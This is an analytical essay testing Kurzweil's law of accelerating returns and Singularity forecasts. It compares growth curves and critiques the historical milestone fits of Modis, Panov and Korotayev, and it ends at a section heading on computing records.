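# Testing the claimed laws of accelerating technological change and the Singularity

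## What the laws claim and what would test them

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast for humans to foresee or control. People who expect it usually base the forecast on a pattern they see in history, that technology has always improved at a rising pace. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. In his version, the rate of change in evolutionary systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially. The idea combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Data can test many of them, but can't test some of what people say about the Singularity.

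### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He described this in one sentence and gave no date, mechanism or figures. In the previous sentence, he quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

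The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not depend on whether technological progress was accelerating beforehand.

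In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's term "singularity". He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. He argued that once such intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vinge, relying mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and suspected that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress.

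Kurzweil announced his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dated human-level AI to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), his fullest short statement of the law, he argued that each stage of evolution uses the more capable methods of the previous stage, so the "rate of progress of an evolutionary process increases exponentially over time". He also argued that as a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and "the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially". He applied this to both living things and technology. In his account, a particular method, which he calls a paradigm, delivers exponential growth until it is exhausted, and then a different method takes over. In his entry in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he attributed the acceleration to innovation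 multiplying what came before instead of adding to it.

Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He calculated that figure from the assumed doubling, and nobody has measured it. Smooth doubling every ten years gives about 14,800 such years in a century, while counting each decade at the speed reached at its end gives close to 20,000 (own arithmetic). The number also has no unit. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, notes that the function in Kurzweil's law is the rate of progress itself, which no instrument measures. Researchers can count transistors, patents, households with a telephone or dollars of output, but they must decide which of these stands for progress before they can test the law.

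The Singularity itself is no better defined. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings from the literature, some of which conflict. Kurzweil uses the term for extreme acceleration. Some other writers use it for the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, when acceleration gives way to slowing. Sandberg also described a version without acceleration, in which machine ability rises at a constant pace from a very low level and passes through the narrow human range so quickly that people experience it as a jump. The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, while describing it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

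### Four growth curves

Whether an exponential curve can have such a point is a matter of mathematics, and so is much else in this dispute. Let y be the level of some quantity, such as calculations per second per dollar, and let t be time in years. One equation contains two of the curves that matter:

dy/dt = k·y^(1+B)

Here dy/dt is the speed at which y grows, k sets the starting pace, and B sets how strongly the level of y feeds back into the pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, k·y^B.

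With B = 0 the percentage growth rate is the same at every level. This is exponential growth, and at 2% a year the quantity doubles about every 35 years. With B above 0 the percentage rate rises as the level rises. This is hyperbolic growth, and its equation gives an infinite value after 1/(B·k·y0^B) years, where y0 is the starting level. If y0 = 1 and growth starts at 2% a year, that happens after 50 years with B = 1 and after 100 years with B = 0.5 (own arithmetic). With B = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

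Such a date is called a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the equation and does not imply that anything in the world becomes infinite. Sandberg compares it to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where those theories stop applying. A hyperbolic curve that fits well up to the present would suggest that some change of regime lies ahead, but not what kind.

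The other two curves are the double exponential, whose percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, and the logistic, whose percentage growth rate falls as the level nears a ceiling K.

| Curve | Formula | Doubling time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = y0·e^(kt) | Constant | No |
| Double exponential | y = a·e^(b·e^(ct)) | Shrinks | No |
| Hyperbolic | y = y0 / (1 − B·k·y0^B·t)^(1/B) | Shrinks towards zero | Yes |
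| Logistic | y = K / (1 + ((K − y0)/y0)·e^(−rt)) | Lengthens; no further doubling after K/2 | No |

An exponential curve has no singular point because every stretch of it has the same shape. If you move along it by one doubling time and halve the scale of the vertical axis, you get the same picture. The "knee" at which the curve seems to turn upwards therefore depends on how the graph is drawn. When grains of rice double from square to square on a chessboard, every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined. Kurzweil uses this story to illustrate explosive growth, though in his telling the trouble starts in the second half of the board. He concedes the mathematical point, writing that growth rates "remain finite", and describes the break in history as one that unenhanced humans would perceive.

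Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the computing record of the twentieth century. It puts the calculations per second that $1,000 buys at 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), which means a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000 (own arithmetic). The theoretical model printed beside the curve assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power times spending, and that spending grows exponentially. Solved correctly, those assumptions also yield a double exponential. But Kurzweil makes an algebra error, and his final formula multiplies out to e^(C·t²), whose growth rate rises by equal amounts each year instead of by equal percentages. The error does little to weaken the idea.

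Sandberg's more basic objection is to the assumption that spending on computers grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to knowledge. Kurzweil did not defend this assumption, yet whether his growth rates stay finite depends on it. If better technology made the economy richer and so raised the spending, the same model would produce a finite-time singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that a small change to a growth equation can make this difference. If y grows at the speed y·(1 + ln y), it follows a double exponential and always stays finite, but if the logarithm is squared, y becomes infinite at a definite date. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify feedback strong enough for the infinite case, partly because infinite knowledge seemed so unlikely. That is a reasonable ground for preferring one equation to another, but it is not evidence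 from the growth record.

The logistic curve raises the opposite worry, that growth with a ceiling can look exponential at first. Its equation is dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level, the logistic curve is only 3% below the exponential after five doublings of the exponential, and about half its value after ten (own arithmetic). If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the two curves are practically the same over the first five doublings. Early data therefore provide almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one, and measurement errors of a few per cent are enough to hide it completely.

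### Six claims that data can check

The oldest claim is that major changes come ever faster. Kurzweil says that evolution took billions of years to produce the first cells, tens of millions for the Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago) and hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*. In his account, early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while a fundamental change of method took a century or two by the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. He adds that the intervals now halve every decade. A list of major changes, compiled by a rule stated beforehand, would count against him if the gaps between the changes stopped shrinking. If the intervals do halve every decade, "a few years" in 2001 should have shrunk to less than a fifth of that by 2026, so fundamental changes of method should now arrive in well under a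 year.

Kurzweil also claims that computing improves faster than exponentially. He plotted 49 machines by speed per $1,000 and reported a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year at the time of writing. If later records show that the doubling time has stopped falling, the claim as he stated it is wrong, even if growth is still exponential. That result would not refute Moore's law, which concerns transistor counts. Vinge predicted that if no Singularity were coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

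A much broader claim extends the pattern to other technologies, with each new one taking over as the last levels off. Kurzweil accepts that every single technology follows an S-curve, but holds that the succession of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. His examples include DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the shrinking of mechanical parts. A technology that levelled off decades ago and had no successor would be a counterexample, but the test needs a deadline and a scope set in advance. Without a deadline, a defender can always say that the successor is on its way. The scope is unclear because Kurzweil writes that the law applies to "all of technology", and also that it can be measured precisely in information-based technologies. Stagnating aircraft speeds would count against only the broader version. Someone who narrows the law to information-based technologies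 after seeing the data has given up most of it.

A fourth claim is that inventions spread ever faster. Vinge expected ideas to do so as the Singularity approached. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. The claim is easy to quantify as the number of years an invention takes to get from, say, a tenth of households to half. If later inventions do not take fewer years, the claim fails. The sample has to include slow and disappointing inventions, because the ones everybody remembers are disproportionately those that spread quickly.

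Good's hypothesis is that intelligence speeds up its own improvement. Kurzweil illustrates it with a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. For the hypothesis to hold, the gains must outrun the growing difficulty of the problems. In the growth equation, this is a question about B for machine intelligence. Each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though the easy improvements usually come first. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if AI systems did a growing share of AI research while AI improved no faster, or improved faster only because companies were spending more on people and chips. Sandberg judges that data on past growth probably can't provide evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, since the feedback loop may not have begun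 during the years the data cover.

In the last claim, Kurzweil argues that evolution moves toward greater intelligence, and that within a couple of centuries of a species inventing computers, its machine intelligence fills the matter around it and expands outwards at close to the speed of light. Since astronomers have found no alien signals, he infers that humanity is probably the first technological civilisation. Finding a civilisation millions of years older than ours that had not spread would be strong evidence against his claim. The absence of signals settles little, because we would expect it if intelligence always spreads and humans are first, but also if intelligence is rare, short-lived or does not spread. The claim about evolution is easier to test because it can be checked against the fossil record.

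One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, inventions could spread faster while research slows down, and computing could follow a plain exponential until an intelligence explosion. Evidence for one claim therefore supports the others less than their shared name suggests.

### What no data can check

Vinge defines the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". If he is right, no present evidence bears on what life would be like afterwards. Kurzweil disagrees and describes that life in detail, with people merging with their machines and copying their minds into software, but there is no present evidence to check his descriptions against either. Dated forecasts can be checked when the date arrives, but undated ones can't be tested this way. For example, no number of uneventful years could contradict Vinge's statement that "If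 the technological Singularity can happen, it will".

Measurement cannot test some of Kurzweil's other statements. He writes that evolution is the purpose of life. He asks whether a software copy of a person would be that person, a philosophical question that even a perfect copy would not settle. He calls the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history" but gives no threshold for a rupture, so the Industrial Revolution might qualify, or nothing might. This is not a fair objection to the six claims above, but confirming those claims would not confirm these other statements.

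### What a fair test needs

A fair test fixes its measure in advance. Kurzweil's computing projection changes its measure partway through. It counts conventional calculations for the twentieth century, but from 2000 onwards it counts the simpler kind that neural networks need, which he reckoned to be at least a hundred times cheaper. He estimated that the switch was worth about six years of progress. There may be good reasons for the switch, but it accounts for part of the curve's rise after 2000.

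The choice of data needs the same caution. Sandberg points out that records are fuller for recent times and that recent events look more dramatic to people living near them, so a list of turning points will tend to show acceleration whether or not there was any. He also warns that people who believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try fitting the curve that produces it. A test should therefore compare curves, checking whether a double exponential or a hyperbola fits better than a plain exponential or a logistic curve. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, fitted a logistic curve to a set of milestones, which Kurzweil then replotted as evidence of acceleration.

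The most common score for comparing how well curves fit data is R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² does not distinguish well between curves that all rise. For example, a plain exponential fitted to points spread evenly along Kurzweil's double exponential from 1900 to 2000 has an R² of about 0.98 on the logarithmic scale, even though it is the wrong type of curve for those points and misses the value for 2000 by a factor of 40 (own arithmetic).

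Another weakness of R² is that it never falls when someone adds a parameter (an adjustable number), so the more flexible curve always seems at least as good. The Bayesian information criterion corrects for this. It scores how improbable the data are under the fitted curve and adds a penalty for each parameter, which grows with the logarithm of the number of data points. A lower score is better. With 49 machines, each extra parameter adds about 3.9 points to the score, so a curve with an additional bend does better only if its closer fit lowers the score by more than that. The criterion assumes that the errors are independent, but in historical series they often are not, because one good decade tends to follow another. The difference in scores can then overstate the evidence for the better-scoring curve.

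The out-of-sample test is the hardest to game. It compares a fitted curve with data that weren't used in the fitting, usually from later years. It exposes both measures chosen to make a law look good and unnecessary parameters, because neither helps a curve match new data. It also distinguishes curves that look nearly the same over the fitted period. Kurzweil's double exponential, published in 2001 and extended to 2025, is about 250,000 times higher than the plain exponential with the R² of 0.98 (own arithmetic). The gap is so wide that even rough figures for computer costs in 2025 are enough to determine which curve came closer.

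## Lists of historical milestones and the curves fitted to them

The claim that major changes come ever faster rests mainly on lists of such changes. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil turned several lists into charts titled "Countdown to Singularity". Modis, who compiled the milestones behind one of those charts, fitted equations to the dates. So did Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist who works on "big history" (the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards). Their curves fit extremely well, but both men concluded that the acceleration was ending.

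### How the countdown charts work

Each point on a countdown chart is one milestone. Its horizontal position is how long ago the milestone happened, and its height is the number of years until the next milestone on the list. For example, Modis puts the wheel and writing 4,907 years ago and the next milestone, which covers Greek democracy and the Buddha, 2,437 years ago, so the wheel and writing go at 4,907 across and 2,470 up. The Industrial Revolution, which came 225 years ago and 125 years before the next milestone, goes at 225 across and 125 up. In two of Kurzweil's three versions, both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points then fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

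That line comes partly from how the chart is constructed rather than from history. The gap after a milestone can never be longer than the time from that milestone to the present, because the next milestone on the list must already have happened. Every point therefore lies below the chart's diagonal. A point can lie far below it only where two milestones are very close together relative to their age, and a list that covers ten billion years with fewer than thirty entries can include few such pairs.

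*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) converts the gaps between milestones into rates, as the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov did in 2003 with his own list. Dividing 1 by the gap in years gives the number of milestones per year, so a gap of 125 years becomes a rate of 0.008. The falling line on the chart then becomes a rising curve that an equation can describe.

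### Thirteen lists merged into one

Modis's first list had 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. In response, Modis combined thirteen lists, with 302 dates in total, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a list that the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer wrote for him. Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that grew longer, in logarithmic steps, the further back they went, choosing them so that each contained one cluster of dates. The peaks of these clusters became 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and plotted the other 27.

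This procedure makes the spacing more regular than in the raw dates. If the buckets lengthen by a roughly constant factor and each one yields a single milestone, the milestones will also be roughly a constant factor apart. The procedure also combines more events into each milestone in the remote past. One milestone, at 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, insects, amphibians and reptiles, events that span about 200 million years in the source lists. By contrast, the twentieth century alone has three milestones.

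The thirteen lists are not independent of one another. Modis himself assigned the exact dates for Sagan's, the museum's and Boyer's lists. The thirteenth list is his own, and he acknowledged that the other twelve had influenced it. He included it partly because he needed data on the twentieth century, which only Sagan's list also covered. Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists on one chart, but one of them was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

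Modis wanted these dates to tell him about complexity, which has no agreed unit. He defined the importance of a milestone by a formula:

importance = added complexity × years until the next milestone

He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, reasoning that a list of only the very biggest events contains events of comparable size. Under that assumption, the complexity a milestone adds is a constant divided by the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by another after 50 years counts as adding twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100 years.

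This calculation derives complexity entirely from the time between milestones. On Modis's definition, the post-war cluster of nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA added about 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, because the next milestone followed after 45 years instead of two billion (own arithmetic). The result depends entirely on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. If they are not, the short gaps between recent milestones could just as well mean that those milestones are smaller. Modis also rescaled the lists so that each gave the same total complexity over the same period, which produced part of the agreement he found between them.

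### Exponential, hyperbolic or logistic

Korotayev pointed out that the pattern, which Kurzweil calls exponential, can't be exponential in calendar time. An exponential rate would make a straight line on a chart with calendar years along the bottom and a logarithmic scale up the side, but the milestones curve sharply upwards. If the rate had always doubled every ten years, as Kurzweil assumed for recent progress, the gaps between milestones in the year 1000 would have been about 10^30 times as long as those in 2000 (own arithmetic), far longer than the age of the universe.

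Korotayev fitted a power law to the 27 milestones and looked for the end date that gave the closest match. The best date was 2029. The best exponent was 1.003, which he rounded to 1, leaving

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola with an R² of 0.999. It gives about one milestone per century around 1829, one per millennium around the year 29 and one per hundred million years around 200 million years ago. On this curve the rate doubles whenever half of the remaining time has gone. Kurzweil's ten-year doubling therefore matches it only around 2009, when 20 years were left (own arithmetic).

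Panov's list gave nearly the same result. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991 marks the end of the last interval. Korotayev's fit to it has an end date of 2027, an exponent of 1.01 and an R² that again rounds to 0.999. He found that Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev wrote that he had at first distrusted both lists and had many complaints about their choice and dating of events. The agreement between the two fits changed his mind. He was also struck that a hyperbola for world population, published by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960, had an end date in 2026.

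Korotayev read the end date of 2029 as a sign of a turning point after which change slows, and did not expect anything to become infinite then. World population left its hyperbola in the early 1970s, half a century before the end date, and has since followed something closer to a logistic curve. He argued that the general acceleration ended at about the same time. The milestones don't show a slowdown. Both lists run into the 1990s, and their last points lie about as close to the hyperbola as the earlier ones do. The evidence for a slowdown comes instead from population and from economic and technological growth.

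He has interpreted the date in different ways. According to IQ.HSE, a magazine of his university in Moscow, he and his colleagues later put the technological singularity in 2106 and still held that global acceleration was over. But Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in the journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences, called it nearly certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2027–2029 and open an era of technological singularity. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the curve gives no reason to prefer either one.

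Modis used each milestone's position in the sequence (first, second, third and so on) as the horizontal axis instead of its date, because recent milestones are so close together in time. He then fitted two curves to the added complexity, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the rate of logistic growth.

Modis's exponential is Korotayev's hyperbola in another form. In Modis's fit, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, and each gap between milestones is the previous gap divided by 2.13. Because the gaps shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total. The next gaps are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and the whole endless series takes about 25 years (own arithmetic). The fit is therefore a hyperbola with an end date when plotted against calendar years. Kurzweil's word "exponential" is defensible only if the horizontal axis counts milestones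 instead of years.

Modis preferred the logistic curve, whose midpoint, the time of fastest growth, falls around 1990. He reported a confidence level of 70% for it and 30% for the exponential. These figures measure how well each curve fits the data on its own, not the odds that it is true. The total squared error, scaled by the uncertainty of each point, allows a direct comparison, and it was 20.2 for the logistic curve and 28.3 for the exponential. With 27 gaps, the Bayesian information criterion penalizes the logistic curve 3.3 points for its one extra parameter. This leaves it 4.8 points ahead (own arithmetic), a moderate lead if the uncertainties are right. However, Modis had only one entry for each milestone of the last hundred years, so he had no spread from which to estimate an error. He assigned these milestones the average error of the others, a choice he called arbitrary.

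The two curves are nearly the same until about 1900, so it is those recent milestones that separate them. After the post-war cluster, the exponential fit predicts a gap of 29 years and the logistic fit predicts one of 42 (own arithmetic). The gap in Modis's list is 45 years. His preference for the logistic curve therefore depends heavily on the absence of a major milestone between 1950 and 1995, in a part of the list that he had largely compiled himself. Including the microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971, would have produced a gap much closer to the exponential prediction.

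Modis also argued from common sense that the exponential could not continue, because it would fit every remaining milestone into the next 26 years, and people then alive would witness all the change that could ever take place. This is a good reason to expect the exponential to break down at some point, but it does not show that it already has or that a logistic curve follows. The logistic fit has strange consequences too. Because the curve is symmetrical, Modis inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life. When he fitted the same curve to Richard Coren's shorter list of 13 evolutionary transitions, the midpoint fell around 1860. Modis considered this exceptionally close to his earlier midpoint of 1990 for so coarse a list, but admitted that the agreement had to be partly luck.

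| Fit | Axis | Milestones | Critical date | What its author made of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korotayev, hyperbola | Calendar years | Modis–Kurzweil | End date 2029 | Slowdown already under way |
| Korotayev, hyperbola | Calendar years | Panov | End date 2027 | Slowdown already under way |
| Panov, geometric series | Calendar years | Panov | End date 2004 | Went on to study the slowing of science and technology |
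| Modis, exponential | Milestone number | Modis | Last milestone before 2026 | Rejected |
| Modis, logistic | Milestone number | Modis | Peak about 1990 | Decline from then on |

### Forecasts that have come due

Modis is one of the few writers on this subject who published dates and later revisited them. In an update to his 2002 article, Modis (2020) noted that the exponential fit had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. Those dates come from adding successive gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years to 1995, the date of the Internet milestone. The logistic fit has a gap of 38 years, which puts the next milestone in 2033 when also counted from 1995. The original article had counted from 2000 and arrived at 2038. Modis suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and he concluded that there was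 no need for the idea of a Singularity.

The exponential did badly in this out-of-sample test. It implied that all the remaining milestones would occur by about 2020 (own arithmetic). However, the forecaster also decided what counted as a milestone, which weakens the test. Smartphones arrived in 2007 and CRISPR gene editing in 2012, and a list-maker who expected acceleration might have counted both. A stronger test would have fixed the criteria in 2002 and had them applied by people who did not know which years the curves predicted.

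The logistic forecast also doesn't match Modis's more recent milestones. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a shorter list of 14 milestones in human history, beginning with the domestication of fire. Modis dates the last one, artificial intelligence together with big data and social media, to 2023, 28 years after the Internet milestone. The 2002 logistic fit predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential fit 13.4 years. The logistic fit was closer, but it predicted slower change than Modis now finds.

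He has fitted a new logistic curve, which puts the next milestone around 2050. He expects that milestone to be a cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and to add less complexity than AI did. He thinks it will mark the start of diminishing returns.

His own table gives little support to that. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The latest is the shortest in the list, and none of the later gaps is longer than the one before. The fitted curve peaks at milestone 13.71. Since Modis fitted it to the complexity of the first thirteen milestones, every data point lies on the rising side, and the decline is an extrapolation. The same was true in 2002, when the last fitted gap belonged to milestone 27 and the peak came at 27.89. Data from before the peak are as poor a guide to the peak as to the ceiling. The R² of 0.98 that Modis reports for the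 new fit measures how closely the curve matches the data on the rising side.

A weaker point in Modis's favor is that the gaps are shrinking by smaller factors. From the first gap of 400,000 years down to the 103-year one, each gap was on average 2.5 times shorter than the one before. Over the last three steps the average is only 1.5 (own arithmetic). A curve near its peak would produce this pattern. But before the twentieth century the factor for individual steps ranged from 1.2 to 6.5, and it averaged 1.7 over an earlier run of three steps, between the first cities and the invention of zero. Three hand-picked dates can't establish a change of trend in a series this uneven.

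The same test applies to Korotayev's hyperbola. Adding up its yearly rate from 2000 to 2026 gives between four and five milestones, which somewhat overstates the forecast because he calculated each rate at the start of a gap, when the rate is lowest. Calculating each milestone from the previous one gives dates of about 2012, 2020, 2024 and August 2026 (own arithmetic). Modis's table has one milestone between 2000 and 2026. If his selection of milestones is roughly right, the hyperbola has failed as a forecast, as Korotayev himself expected in 2018. Kurzweil's stronger claim, that the intervals halve every decade, does worse. It implies that the 46-year gap that began in 1949 should have been followed by one of about two years (own arithmetic), but Modis found one of 28 years.

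### Why evenly chosen dates produce the hyperbola

A fit with an R² of 0.999 over billions of years seems to call for an explanation in terms of evolution or history. But much of it follows from the way the rate is defined. Let T be the time from one milestone to some end date, and suppose that the next milestone comes when the remaining time has shrunk to T/r, where r is a fixed ratio. The gap between the two is

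T − T/r = T·(r − 1)/r

and the rate, one divided by the gap, is

rate = [r/(r − 1)] / T

This is Korotayev's equation, with r/(r − 1) in place of 2.054. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with a slope of −1. The derivation does not depend on what happened at the milestones, so the equation holds for any list of events whose dates have the same spacing. A constant of 2.054 corresponds to an r of about 1.95, so the remaining time roughly halves from each milestone to the next.

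The fit is only a very lenient test of whether the ratio stays roughly constant. In the Modis–Kurzweil list the ratio, measured to 2029, varies from 1.5 to 4 (own arithmetic). This barely lowers R², because the gaps range over eight powers of ten, and a 50% error in one of them is hardly visible on that scale. Where the ratio r is 2 or more, r/(r − 1) lies between 1 and 2, so the rate can't vary by more than a factor of two, however unevenly the list-maker spaces the dates.

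The hyperbola fits random dates nearly as well. With 27 dates placed at random on a logarithmic time axis covering the same span, the fit would typically have an R² of about 0.97 (own arithmetic). The real lists are more evenly spaced than that, and in Modis's case the buckets contribute to the regularity. Panov used no buckets, but anyone who picks out a few major turning points will tend to merge events that lie close together, which also evens out the spacing.

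The end date is even less certain than the shape of the curve. With the slope held at −1, the 27 milestones give an R² of 0.9989 for an end date of 2029, matching Korotayev's figure, but they also give 0.9987 for 2004 and for 2060, and 0.998 for 2100 (own arithmetic). The fit changes so little because moving the end date by a few decades noticeably changes the remaining time for only the last few milestones. If the list stops at the Renaissance, every end date from 1500 to 2500 has an R² of about 0.998. The close agreement between 2027 and 2029 is therefore weak evidence for an end date around then. Panov got 2004 from his own list with a slightly different method. Korotayev warned against taking the match between the dates too seriously and attributed much of it to coincidence.

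The fit rules out both an even spread of milestones over calendar time and a plain exponential rate. The events that Modis and Panov chose get closer together toward the present on every scale, from billions of years down to centuries. The fit can't show whether milestones really became more frequent or whether Modis and Panov chose a larger share of the recent ones.

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, came close to conceding the general point. He applied his method to the phases of the early universe, such as the formation of the first atomic nuclei, measuring time forwards from the Big Bang. The fit had an R² of 0.999996, a correlation the paper calls too good. Each phase lasted so much longer than everything before it that the gap between two successive events is practically the same as the time from the Big Bang to the later one. The curve therefore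 follows from the definition, "independent of the data", and he concluded that the fit was not a good test for a singularity trend. He did not extend this verdict to the milestones of life and human history, where the ratio between successive times is two or three instead of many thousands. The same algebra applies to those milestones, although the effect is weaker.

The paper proposes another test, which numbers the events in order and checks whether the logarithm of their time rises by equal steps. Ten events from the early universe gave an R² of 0.97. This test is also easy to pass, because numbers arranged in order always rise. Ten dates placed at random on a logarithmic scale would typically give about 0.9 (this report's calculation). Neither test includes a comparison with lists of arbitrary dates.

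### The view from the present

People who draw up lists of milestones can easily produce constant ratios without meaning to, because of the bias towards recent events that Sandberg warned about. A writer covering everything from the Big Bang to the Internet in 25 entries will give a few to the last century, a few to the last thousand years and a few to the last ten thousand. These entries are spread evenly over powers of ten, counted back from the writer's own day, which by the derivation above produces a hyperbola with an end date close to the time of writing.

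Sagan's list shows how strongly a list's layout can control the spacing of its milestones. He compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second stands for about 475 years. From 4,800 years ago onwards, his entries come every 400 or 500 years, roughly one per second, with no acceleration up to the present. Modis noticed this and concluded that the time buckets had influenced Sagan's choice of entries more than the events had. He treated this as a flaw peculiar to Sagan's list, but his own merged list also uses time buckets, which are logarithmic.

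The writer Kevin Kelly argued more broadly, in an essay on his website The Technium called *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that a chart of this sort, with both axes logarithmic, will show a singularity at time zero, "that is, now", whenever anyone draws it. When he reposted the essay twenty years later, he added that a technological singularity would always appear to be about to happen, and so would never come. His argument applies fully to Kurzweil's charts, whose horizontal axis counts back from the present and so fixes the end date there. It applies less directly to Korotayev, who estimated the date from the data and got 2029 for a list that ends around 2000. But this difference matters less than it seems to, because 2004 would have fit the data almost as well.

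Older attempts fit Kelly's description fairly well. Korotayev mentions that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a similar critical date for human history and got 1921, twelve years ahead. A second version of the calculation gave 2025, which is not what one would expect from Kelly's argument. Panov presented his analysis in 2003 and got 2004. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, writing in 2001, got 1981. These calculations used different methods and lists, so the comparison is only suggestive.

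The Weber–Fechner law in psychology gives a more exact version of the objection. It holds that people perceive differences relative to the size of what they are comparing. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 needs a difference of about 100 grams to tell one kilogram from something heavier. If people judge the past in the same way, the last century seems long, but a century a million years ago seems negligible. Milestones that feel evenly spaced will then have ages that differ by a constant ratio, and the hyperbola fitted to them will come from how people perceive time.

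In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) responded to this objection. He accepted that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce series with a hyperbolic shape, but maintained that the pattern in the Modis–Kurzweil and Panov lists comes mainly from a real hyperbolic acceleration of evolution on Earth. The shape of the lists can't support this claim, because both explanations predict the same shape. He needs evidence that doesn't depend on a list-maker's judgement.

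Modis and Panov shared no sources, so neither copied the other, and their agreement might be evidence that the curve records real turning points. But both looked back from around 2000 and drew on the geology and archaeology of their time. If human perception creates the pattern, it would do so for both of them. Korotayev stresses how little the two lists have in common for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago. He takes this as proof of their independence, which it may be, but it also weakens the claim that the curve records real turning points. When two largely different sets of events give the same curve, the curve probably does not depend on picking the right events.

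World population is a better candidate, since its estimates do not depend on anyone's opinion of what was important. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and that the gaps between them shrank by about the same factor. This could be because more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. But the numerical match adds less evidence than it appears to, because if population is proportional to 1/(2027 − t), it must rise between any two milestones by the same factor by which the time remaining to 2027 falls. Population figures can support a real acceleration over the last several thousand years, but not over the four billion years before there were people.

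*The Singularity in Big History*, an overview of this debate, lists a third position besides the singularity and the logistic curve, which is that there is no pattern. Milestone lists written in other periods could help to decide. If history accelerates towards a fixed date, lists written in 1800 and 1900 should both give an end date in the twenty-first century, within the wide margin that such lists allow. If the pattern comes from the observer, the first list should give an end date shortly after 1800 and the second shortly after 1900. This test would require that their authors compiled the lists without acceleration in mind, and that the curve is fitted to the events they chose, not to a modern selection from the same years.

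## Records of computing speed and cost

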